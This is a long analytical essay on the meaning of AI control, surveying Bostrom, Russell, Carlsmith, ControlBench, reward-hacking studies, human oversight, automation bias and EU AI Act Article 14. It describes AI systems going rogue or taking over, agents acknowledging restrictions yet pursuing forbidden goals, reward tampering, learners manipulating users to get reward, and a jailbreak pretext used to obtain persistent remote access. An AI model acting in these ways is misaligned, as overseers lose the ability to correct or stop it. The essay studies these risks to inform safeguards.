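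A more cautious design leaves control to an ordinary controller rather than the language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of models in networks and physical machinery, treats the model's error as an outside disturbance, like *w* in the numerical example. The controller has to keep the system within limits despite that error. With the correction −0.7*x* and a start at 0, errors of at most 1 per step cannot push the state beyond 2, whatever their timing. The survey also covers safety filters, which keep the machine within a safe set of states by checking the commands a language model generates. In the version of the example with capped corrections, such a filter would have to keep the state below 5.

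This approach can work without anyone understanding the model, but it needs a reliable upper limit on the model's error. For a steering angle or a motor current, engineers can impose that limit by cutting off extreme values. For an agent that writes emails or changes code, it is much less clear what unit to measure error in, because a single wrong character can do more damage than a page of nonsense.

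## Control and alignment

Feedback corrects what a system does. Developers can also use training to change what a system is inclined to do, so that it needs less correction. Whether this counts as control is an old disagreement. Early writers on the control of advanced AI included it as a matter of course, and some used "AI control" mainly for this kind of work, which researchers now call alignment. Others keep "control" for the safeguards that remain if alignment fails. The broad definition sides with the inclusive view, since developers train systems partly to make them safe, reliable and robust. But shaping a system's goals and restricting its actions can fail for different reasons, and a single name for both can hide this. (What an AI system "wants" is shorthand here for the goals that best explain its behaviour. It need not imply any feelings.)

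### Bostrom's control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "the control problem" a standard phrase. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds in many general fields. In Bostrom's formulation, the control problem is how the sponsor of a project can ensure that it produces a superintelligence that "would realize the sponsor's goals" (quoted in Rudnick, 2019, *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*).

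According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom finds two problems here. The sponsor must get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, as any employer must. The developers must then get the AI to do what they want, and they cannot rely on watching its behaviour, because a badly motivated AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop. Bostrom therefore looks for other methods. One group, capability control, limits what the AI can do:

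- Boxing restricts its contact with the outside world.
- Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals.
- Stunting limits its abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary.

The other group, motivation selection, shapes what the AI wants. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, explains its four methods and their weaknesses:

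- Direct specification means programming the right rules or goals into the system, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots follow. But a robot that must never let a human come to harm might put everyone into an artificial coma.
- Domesticity gives the AI goals that it can meet by acting on a small scale in a narrow setting. The usual example is an "oracle" that only answers questions, though even an oracle might seize vast resources to make sure its answers are right.
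- Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out its own standards, such as asking what people would want after long reflection. A slight mistake in the procedure could be disastrous.
- Augmentation starts with a mind that already has good motives, such as a human's, and makes it more intelligent. This could magnify the person's flaws or corrupt the motives.

Both terms are slightly older than the book, since Armstrong's *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) lists "motivational control" and "capability control" among its keywords. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes the same division and reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence. This tradition therefore treats selecting an AI's motives as a form of control, and as the more important form in the long run.

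Some of the methods are hard to classify as either control or alignment. Incentives don't change the AI's goals, but they work only if it has goals that the rewards can serve. Domesticity is meant to confine the AI as a box would, but it relies on the AI's motives instead of external barriers.

### Christiano and Russell

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, went further and used "AI control" as the name of the whole problem. *Scalable AI control* defines it as the problem of making AI systems do what people want as well as they can. More precisely, the aim is to narrow the gap between how well such systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. To compare the two, Christiano proposes measuring performance on intermediate goals that are useful for almost any values.

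By this standard, a control technique can fail without causing harm. Suppose developers train a car to copy an expert human driver. A human takes a few hundred milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car learns to wait that long, however good the AI becomes. A car that pursued goals such as a smooth, quick ride without crashes could do better. Christiano calls the copying technique unscalable because a car trained this way falls further behind one that pursues such goals as AI improves. The broad definition is less demanding, since it would count the technique as control if it kept the car safe.

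A reinforcement learner that gets its reward when a user presses a button has a more dangerous weakness, because this form of control gets worse as the learner becomes more capable. While its abilities are limited, the user can teach it useful tasks. Once it knows more about a task than the user does, it may learn to produce results that only look good, or to manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button.

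Yampolskiy collects more than 30 definitions of the control problem and related terms. One set forms a hierarchy in which AI safety is the widest term, covering misuse, robustness, reliability, security, privacy and AI control. Control means ensuring that AI systems try to do the right thing, and value alignment is one aspect of it. The broad definition also places alignment within control, but it counts reliability and robustness as aims of control rather than as separate parts of AI safety.

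Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Three years earlier, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had used "control" only for human control over a system already in operation. The book connects such control to the system's goals. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human choices as evidence about it, which gives the machines a reason to let people switch them off.

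Suppose an AI thinks that an action would be worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI waits and leaves the user able to switch it off, a user who knows the right answer will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is higher than either alternative.

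The result changes if the user makes mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. If the AI becomes 95 percent confident that the action is good, waiting is better only if the user is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. In general, an AI with this motive defers to people only while it expects them to make fewer mistakes than it would. Alignment of this kind can make a system controllable, but the effect may fade as the system grows more confident, even when that confidence is misplaced and people most need the switch.

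### Options and motivations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's two groups of methods with a spectrum. In Carlsmith's *How might we solve the alignment problem*, an AI's capabilities and environment determine its options, and its motivations determine how it ranks them. Option control shapes the options, and motivation control shapes the ranking. The extreme form of option control should prevent a takeover even by an AI with arbitrarily bad motivations, which brings it close to the narrow definition of AI control. The extreme form of motivation control should prevent a harmful takeover even by an AI with every option open to it. Carlsmith stresses the large space between these extremes. For example, most employees are somewhat reluctant to steal from their employer, but the employer also makes stealing difficult and the law makes it unattractive.

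Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), describes an AI as going rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. A simplified version of this condition is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *N*

where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *G* the value it places on success, *F* its dislike of failure, *I* its aversion to the means, and *N* the value it places on cooperating. With *p* = 0.5, *G* = 100, *F* = 50, *I* = 0 and *N* = 10, the left side is 25 and the AI goes rogue. Option control could lower *p* to 0.3, which brings the left side down to −5, or raise *N* to 30 by rewarding cooperation. Motivation control could raise *I* to 20, which brings the left side down to 5. Smaller measures can also work together. Lowering *p* to 0.45, raising *I* to 5 and raising *N* to 15 would each fail alone, but in combination they leave 12.5 on the left and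 15 on the right.

Developers do not know these numbers. They may also underestimate *p*, because a very capable AI may find strategies that no human would think of or notice in progress. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty for option control. Limiting the AI's capabilities can't fully solve it, since a full superintelligence is by definition vastly better than humans at every cognitive task. Carlsmith concludes that option control is most promising for earlier systems, and that anyone building a superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of motivation control.

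### Everything short of changing the policy

A narrower definition limits control to measures that don't change the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Under this definition, monitoring, limits on capability and an off switch are control, while choosing rewards or training data is alignment. Although Carlsmith also speaks of "motivation control", he draws a similar distinction in an online comment, where control is influence over the options available to an AI and alignment is influence over which of those options it is motivated to pursue.

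The best reason to separate control from alignment is that safeguards help most when they fail independently. Suppose training leaves a model with dangerous goals in one case out of ten, and a barrier outside the model fails to stop such a model one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the combined risk is one in a hundred. If the barrier is a second copy of the same model reviewing the first copy's work, the same training flaw may affect both, and the risk could be close to one in ten. A list that counts two "controls" in either case doesn't show this difference.

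Still, whether a measure changes the policy is a poor test for separating control from alignment. Training a model to halt when told to changes its policy so that the off switch works. Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, changes its policy to limit a capability. The activation steering described in the previous section changes how a running model behaves without changing its parameters. A filter leaves the language model's policy unchanged but changes the policy of the chatbot as a whole. A measure can therefore change a system's policy without working through its motives, and the argument about independent failures depends only on whether the measure works through motives.

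Another dispute is about timing. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that developers could give an AI an instruction while it is still weak, which it would keep as it made itself superintelligent. Rudnick denies that this would be genuine control, and argues that humans logically cannot control a superintelligence because anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. Rudnick admits that less intelligent things can sometimes control more intelligent ones, as when a parasitic fungus makes an ant climb a plant and bite down on a leaf. The premise therefore covers only artificial superintelligence, a restriction that avoids this counterexample but gives no reason to believe the premise.

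Control theory offers a better description of goals instilled in advance. Training is a closed loop, because developers adjust the model's parameters in response to its behaviour. If they then release the model and stop correcting it, its goals work like the setting of a heater on a timer. Alignment is then a form of open-loop control of the released system, and its success depends on how the model behaves in situations its training did not include.

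### A car told to stop

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how freely the system interprets commands. A person in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car takes the words literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it applies common sense and stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
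- Under aligned control, it works out what the passenger probably wants. If it infers that the passenger needs a toilet, it drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command. It might stop at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, adopt the scheme but rename aligned control "intention-based" to avoid confusion with alignment in general. They describe a trade-off. A system that takes orders literally can do harm by following bad orders or misreading good ones. Giving it more freedom to interpret orders reduces this danger but also the developers' control over what it does.

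In the example, the car becomes less obedient at each step. The literal car decides nothing itself. With common sense, it chooses when and where to stop, and with a model of the passenger's intentions, it treats the command as a clue to what the passenger wants. The car that stops at the gym does so without any command. In this last case, the matrix *B* in the equations of the previous section, which describes how inputs affect the state, has become zero, and the system fails Kalman's test of controllability. "Delegated control" is therefore an odd name, since the car decides. The passenger keeps some control only if they can revoke the delegation.

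Whether the trade-off is real depends on what control means. *Impossibility Results in AI*, the survey discussed earlier, says that one system controls another if it can influence the other to reach the states that the first desires. In this sense, a passenger who wanted a toilet has more control over the car that drives to a rest stop than over the one that stops in traffic. If control instead means that a command has a fixed and predictable effect, the car that takes commands literally is easier to control. Most people want both kinds of control, and they can largely have both in a car that interprets ordinary requests freely but follows the command from a red button exactly.

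Uuk and colleagues also argue that people cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict. This is too strong, because people can often correct an action they did not predict. A passenger who cannot guess which rest stop the car will choose can still reject the choice. Unpredictable actions are a much greater problem when they happen too fast for anyone to correct or cannot be undone.

In the same paper, Uuk and colleagues say that alignment with the developers' goals is sufficient for control but not necessary, since outside safeguards might control a misaligned system. They are right that it is not necessary, but whether it is sufficient again depends on the meaning of control. A car without a brake pedal might always drive exactly as its makers intended, and they would get the results they wanted. But it would not be controllable in the ISO sense, because nobody could intervene. If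 the makers later changed their minds, they might be unable to change the car's behaviour.

Yampolskiy claims more broadly that nobody can fully control advanced AI. One argument uses the order "Disobey!", which even a perfectly obedient system cannot carry out, because obeying it would mean disobeying. This shows that no system can follow every sentence phrased as an order, but it does not affect a car that has to obey only "stop", "slow down" and "turn". *Impossibility Results in AI*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, marks the uncontrollability result as not fully rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". Yampolskiy also accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

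### Yielding to authority

A dependable red button is roughly what *Position*, the 2026 paper by Yige Li, Yunhao Feng and Jun Sun, demands for AI agents. It defines controllability as the ability of a system to remain reliably open to interruption, overriding, redirection and constraint by explicit signals while it runs, and to stay as useful as usual when there are no such signals. Its central claim is that alignment does not guarantee this. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, whereas controllability concerns what happens when somebody with authority needs it to do something else. The paper sets out five requirements:

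- Authority means that signals with higher priority prevail over the user's aims and the agent's plans.
- Interruptibility means that a stop signal halts the agent in time and also prevents it from continuing by another route.
- Runtime enforceability means that the system can block forbidden actions during operation, without relying on training to discourage them.
- Persistence means that a restriction stays in force through long tasks and attempts to get around it.
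- Auditability means that logs let people check what happened afterwards.

Training could help with authority, but it cannot provide runtime enforceability as the paper defines it. The requirements therefore cover both the model's dispositions and the properties of the system around it.

Li, Feng and Sun built ControlBench to test current agents on 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six categories: retaining unauthorised access to a system, tampering with trusted software, running unauthorised commands, extracting hidden instructions, evading rules and gathering internal information. Each task should contain an objective, a restriction, a forbidden course of action and a criterion for judging failure. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model. They could read and write files, run commands and use the web, inside isolated containers that held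 fake passwords and keys.

The researchers compared a plain agent with two protected versions. SafeSkills added publicly available safety rules, and AutoSkills selected rules automatically, including some it had learned from earlier sessions. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent made material progress on the forbidden course of action.

| Agent | All tasks | Gathering internal information | Keeping unauthorised access |
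|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SafeSkills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| AutoSkills | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Li, Feng and Sun conclude that existing safeguards reduce risk slightly but do not provide reliable control. The figures support the narrower claim that the model tested, which is now much weaker than the strongest ones, often carried out dangerous tasks even with extra safety rules. It is less clear that the figures measure a failure to yield.

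The tasks are part of the reason. The researchers generated candidate tasks with jailbreak methods, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will accept it. In one example, the user asks the agent to add a key that gives permanent remote access to a computer, under the pretext of a security audit. In another, the agent plays a specialist who inspects low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict. Neither example, as printed, includes a stop signal or any other order from a higher authority. The paper states that every task contains an explicit restriction, but its quality criteria also allow implicit ones. An agent that overlooks an implicit restriction may have misjudged the request rather than defied an order.

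The scoring has the same weakness. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified each session as harmful or not and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. According to the published description, this model was given the goal of the attack and the jailbreak method, but its form had no separate entry for whether the agent had received a control signal and obeyed it. An agent that refused every request would score a perfect 0, even if it ignored every attempt to redirect it. Doing whatever the current user said would earn a very bad score, although it is in one sense extreme obedience. The score may therefore measure resistance to misuse as much as willingness to accept authority.

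A more direct test would give an agent harmless tasks and interrupt some of them at random. The quantity of interest would be

P(continues | no signal) − P(continues | stop signal)

which is 1 for a perfectly responsive agent and 0 for one that ignores the signal. The first term matters because the definition also requires the system to remain useful when nobody intervenes. ControlBench reports nothing comparable to it. Researchers could then repeat the test with harmful tasks, longer delays and signals from people without authority, which the agent should ignore.

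The comparison between the three agents is also weaker than it looks. If the 900 tasks per agent are treated as independent samples, the drop from 0.63 to 0.58 is only a little more than twice its standard error of about 0.023. The plain agent also had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the protected ones had 600 seconds and five retries, so some of the small improvement may come from the shorter sessions.

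Those time limits are a simple form of interruption that does not rely on the agent's cooperation. The paper's five requirements call for much more of this kind of enforcement, but the experiment did not test it. Li, Feng and Sun say their proposed design is not a finished system. Their most relevant observation is that agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious language and kept working towards the forbidden goal. That is a failure to yield, and a filter that reads only the final answer could miss it. They do not report how often it happened.

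### What training can ensure

Bostrom asked how a developer can *ensure* that an AI has the right goals. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith argues that this is difficult mainly because nobody can test an AI's goals both safely and directly. If safety depends on an AI choosing not to seize power when it could, a direct test would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. Developers can test only in less dangerous situations and must then hope that the behaviour carries over.

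Existing tests give little assurance that it does. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception, in models released up to mid-2025. None had high external validity, so none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Two found evidence of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers intended. This evidence includes simple cheating that generalised to direct tampering with the reward and persisted despite standard countermeasures. Such behaviour was rare, and the studies did not confirm that it arises under natural conditions, but it suggests that training can generalise in ways developers do not want.

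The meaning of a test score also depends on how the model was trained. Two models might do equally well on a test, one because it has learned something general and the other because it was trained on similar cases. Anyone who uses such a score as evidence of control needs to know what the training data contained.

Even an excellent test result leaves a fair amount of risk. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Over a million similar tasks, that would mean up to about 1,000 incidents. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, a model whose good behaviour generalises poorly could misbehave more often than this.

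Training counts as AI control on the broad definition because developers use it to make harm less likely, although, like the other safeguards in use, it offers no guarantee. Training differs from a filter mainly in how developers find out it has failed. They can attack a filter thousands of times in the laboratory and fix each gap they find, but a model with bad goals may pass every test they can safely run, and the problem may appear only when the model has the power to do serious damage.

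## Control and oversight

Tests before release can miss a model's worst behaviour, so companies and regulators also want people to supervise AI systems in use. They often use "human oversight" and "human control" interchangeably. A person with control of a driverless forklift can stop it and may prevent an accident, while a person who oversees it by reading its logs afterwards can at most help prevent the next one. The broad definition counts both as AI control if their purpose is to keep the forklift safe, but assessing how much safety they provide still requires distinguishing between them.

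### Preventing failures and finding them

Manheim and Homewood base their distinction between control and oversight partly on management research. In a 2017 study of company boards, Cullen and Brennan found that writers often used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. They proposed reserving "control" for "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and "oversight" for watching other people's activities without acting directly. For example, a board oversees a warehouse when it reads the quarterly accident figures, while a shift manager exercises control by closing an aisle.

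For AI systems, Manheim and Homewood add two dimensions from a 2021 framework for autonomous weapons by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum. One is time: before, during or after use. The other is the layer at which a measure works, which can be technical, sociotechnical (people and machines working together) or governance (policies, institutions and law). Control consists of technical and sociotechnical measures that act before or during use, and its aim is to prevent failures. Everything that happens afterwards, and everything at the governance layer, is oversight. For the forklift, the nine combinations might look like this:

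| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Speed limiter (control) | Automatic braking (control) | Software analysis of the logs (oversight) |
| Sociotechnical | Training for operators (control) | Operator presses stop (control) | Supervisor reviews a near miss (oversight) |
| Governance | Board adopts a safety policy (oversight) | Government inspector visits (oversight) | Court awards damages (oversight) |

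"After use" means after the actions under review, so a supervisor who looks back at yesterday's near miss belongs in the last column even if the forklift is still running.

Manheim and Homewood then divide oversight into active and passive kinds. Active oversight can be preventive, as when a red team attacks a system before release to find its faults, or remedial, as when an operator watches a running system and corrects its mistakes. Passive oversight, which does not need a person's continuous attention, can also be remedial. For example, a bank may discover a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it, or an applicant may appeal an automated decision to a human. Passive oversight can have some value even when it leaves the failure uncorrected. A company that must disclose its accidents has a reason to avoid them, and its competitors can learn from the reports. Manheim and Homewood see this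 as an argument against letting companies keep accidents secret.

This typology does not quite follow from the two dimensions. Red-teaming is technical work done before use, so by the table it should be control, but Manheim and Homewood classify it as oversight. They treat a person who watches a live system and steps in as both human control and active oversight. Cullen and Brennan's older distinction between acting and watching handles these cases better. Red-teaming is oversight, whenever it happens, because it finds faults without removing them. The person watching the live system is overseeing it until they press stop, which is control.

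It also explains the claim that preventive oversight needs control. The chance that oversight prevents a failure is

P(someone detects it in time) × P(the intervention works | someone detects it in time)

Oversight can prevent a system's failures only if the system is controllable. If nobody can intervene, even perfect detection won't prevent a failure.

The claim fails in one case if control excludes governance, as Manheim and Homewood propose. Suppose a red team finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice, and the board cancels the model's release. This governance decision prevents the harm without any technical or operational measure. The claim holds in this case if control includes any power to "terminate action", as in the definition from management research.

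### Moving the boundary

Manheim and Homewood test their distinction between control and oversight on a factory where an automated line makes products and a quality control inspector rejects the bad ones. If the line and quality control are two separate systems, the inspector provides active oversight of the line and corrects its mistakes. If they form a single sociotechnical system, the same inspector is a human in the loop and part of the system's control. They leave the choice between these two views to management, but add that it can affect how people run the system.

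Whether the inspection is control or oversight depends on which failure the managers want to prevent. Suppose the line makes 1,000 parts, 20 of them faulty, and the inspector finds 18 of the 20. The line's fault rate is 2 percent, but the factory ships 982 parts, of which 2 are faulty, so customers see a rate of about 0.2 percent. If the managers want to keep faulty parts from reaching customers, the inspection happens before the failure and is control. If they want to avoid making faulty parts at all, perhaps because the material is expensive, the inspection happens after the failure and is oversight.

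A filter that blocks a chatbot's answers works like the inspector. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar case, in which a reasoning model considers an unacceptable answer in its preliminary working and then leaves it out of its final answer. They classify this correction as control, though it seems to come after the fact, because they treat the whole reasoning model as the system. A separate filter is likewise control if the failure is a user receiving instructions for a weapon, because it acts before the user sees them. If the failure is the model writing the instructions, the filter is oversight, and its record of blocked answers may help developers retrain the model.

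A single filter can fall into both categories, depending on when it acts. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that withdraws the text halfway through prevents the user from reading the second half, but can only limit the damage from the first. With an agent, the output may be a command to delete a database, and a filter that checks the command after the computer has carried it out cannot prevent the deletion.

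Manheim and Homewood count a safeguard as a control even if it fails, as is usual in risk management. If a user gets around a safeguard by changing the model's instructions or retraining the model, an investigator would therefore ask how strong the safeguard was, as well as whether there was one.

### People in and on the loop

To control a system, somebody must either define in advance what it may do or judge its actions as they happen. Engineers can define the limits of a car's fuel injection because they can describe every relevant situation. Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible to design such controls for a system whose context changes or whose range of action has no fixed bounds, at least until researchers can build reliable models of the world around it. Their claim is too strong for individual limits. A €100 cap on an agent's spending holds even in situations nobody foresaw,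 though it prevents only one kind of harm. Many other harms can't be prevented by such a simple limit, so developers often rely on a person to judge the system's actions.

A person is "in the loop" if a decision takes effect only after they have contributed to it, usually by approving it. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. Neither position guarantees influence on the outcome. The word "loop" often refers to a scheme by the military strategist John Boyd, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Manheim and Homewood point out that most of the complexity in Boyd's scheme is in orientation, where people work out what their observations mean. A reviewer who sees only the computer's summary and two buttons makes the decision after the computer has already interpreted the observations.

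The simplest reason a person overseeing an AI system may have no control over it is that the system acts faster than they can respond. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires detection and intervention to be faster than the system's safety-relevant actions. Suppose an agent deletes one file every two seconds, and the person watching needs 40 seconds to notice a mistake and another 20 to stop it. By then the agent has deleted 30 files. The paper proposes slowing the system down or holding back its outputs until oversight can keep up. How much slowing is necessary depends on when the harm becomes permanent. A minute's delay hardly matters if a backup keeps every file for a day, but if the agent is sending confidential emails, even one may do permanent harm.

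Human overseers can lose attention even when they have enough time. Pilots monitor automatic flight systems, nurses monitor infusion pumps and workers monitor caged robots. Manheim and Homewood note that human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue can still lead to failures, even though these machines have strict operating limits. AI systems make oversight harder because they produce more than people can read. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and criticises it for not properly specifying how its human oversight would work. The review also rejects the comparison of AI systems with human employees. Among other differences, AI systems can make more correlated mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, while employees make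 different mistakes, some of which their colleagues may notice.

Researchers have proposed "scalable oversight" methods to make limited human supervision go further, mostly for training models and supervising ones that outperform people. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, and no known literature on how people themselves could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research.

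More reviewers would not help if none of them understood what they were reviewing. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes code in a complex program. Automatic tests or formal proofs can check such changes, but Manheim and Homewood consider real-time human oversight meaningless here, because often even the program's developers don't understand the effects. This argument applies best to large, poorly documented programs, since a programmer can properly review a ten-line change to a small script.

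A reviewer may also understand a decision and still be unable to refuse it. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems that include people only to "check a box", with no provision for their independent judgement. This can happen even when reviewers are allowed to refuse. If approval takes one click, refusal takes a written report, and the employer measures how many cases each reviewer closes per hour, most reviewers will learn to approve.

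Reviewers with expertise and the freedom to disagree can still accept a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for signs of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

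| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accepting every suggestion would have given 28 correct ratings out of 40, or 70 percent. Weighted in the same way, the results for the three groups come to about 62, 64 and 71 percent. The very experienced radiologists therefore did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion. The others did worse, because they rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones. Real systems should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and no real patients were waiting for the results of this experiment. But better systems make the reviewer's task harder in one respect. If suggestions are right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who rejects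 even a tenth of the correct ones will introduce more errors than the system made.

Manheim and Homewood argue that the presence of a human does not by itself show that supervision is meaningful. They want developers to document the risk that each method addresses, the person's role, the conditions under which the method works, the ways it can fail and a plan for reviewing it. These conditions can lapse even if the system does not change. For example, a self-driving car may rely on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, but this safeguard is lost if parents start using the car to send their children to school alone.

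They also suggest a simple measure of supervision:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose a reviewer checks 10 percent of an agent's actions, notices half of the failures among them and can still correct 80 percent of those. If failures are spread evenly across actions, the reviewer corrects 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 percent of all failures. If a program instead selects the most suspicious tenth of the actions, and these contain 70 percent of the failures, the reviewer corrects 28 percent with the same amount of work. This calculation requires defining coverage as the share of failures that reach the reviewer, which is harder to measure than the share of actions.

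Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about limited and well-understood systems, but for many proposed autonomous systems, they doubt that oversight or control is a viable way to reduce the risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

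The provider, usually the system's developer, can build oversight measures into it or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
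- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The article's title is "Human oversight", but the last two abilities are control in Manheim and Homewood's sense. In general, the law doesn't require a person in the loop, meaning someone who approves each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. The second reviewer adds little if both defer to the same confidence score, since their mistakes are then no longer independent.

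The mammography results suggest that the requirement on automation bias may be weak, because knowing about a bias does not show a reviewer which suggestion is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn recruiters against trusting a ranking too much, but the employer decides how much time they have for each application.

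An overseer of such a ranking can have all five abilities and still miss the harm. A recruiter with 400 ranked applications may be free to override any ranking but have time to read only the first 30 applications. If the system wrongly ranks a good candidate 380th, the recruiter won't see the mistake and so won't correct it. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, so a regulator could object to this arrangement, but the article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

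Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that would help companies comply. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment system without the oversight that a new one would need.

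### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics feared that a soldier who merely approved a computer's targets would satisfy a simple demand for human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of moral responsibility on which people control their actions if the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two conditions:

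- Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing requires that people can trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

A landmine can satisfy the tracing condition without satisfying the tracking condition. The officer who orders soldiers to lay it may know exactly how it works and accept full responsibility for what it does. But the mine explodes whether a child or an enemy soldier steps on it, so it does not respond to the strongest reason not to explode.

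The reverse can also happen, where a system tracks the right reasons but nobody has the understanding that tracing requires. Suppose a hospital system ranks emergency patients well, putting a child who cannot breathe ahead of an adult with a sprained ankle and changing the order when a patient gets worse. Several companies supplied its parts, and none of their engineers understands the whole system. The doctors wrongly believe that it sorts patients by arrival time.

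On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A car's fuel injection is too fast for any human to supervise, but it responds to the driver's foot and the state of the engine, and its engineers understand it and can answer for it. A soldier who approves a target every few seconds is in the loop, but may understand too little to meet the tracing condition, and the weapon may not respond to the presence of civilians.

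Researchers can partly test tracking by changing one morally relevant fact, such as whether a person in front of a self-driving car is on the road or the pavement, and checking whether the car's behaviour changes as it should. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues require a similar sensitivity of AI systems, in addition to robustness. Such a test doesn't settle whose reasons matter, and a car that tracks one person's reasons perfectly may ignore another's. The passenger may want to arrive quickly, while the pedestrian wants to cross safely and the manufacturer wants to avoid lawsuits.

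Tracing is less closely connected to the broad definition of AI control. Finding a responsible person does not by itself make a system safer, as the landmine example shows. The hospital system might treat patients well for years without a responsible person, but when it fails, nobody will know enough to correct it quickly. Manheim and Homewood likewise treat accountability as something that oversight can support but does not guarantee. Tracing therefore contributes to safety mainly through the knowledge it requires, while the requirement of moral responsibility serves a separate purpose.

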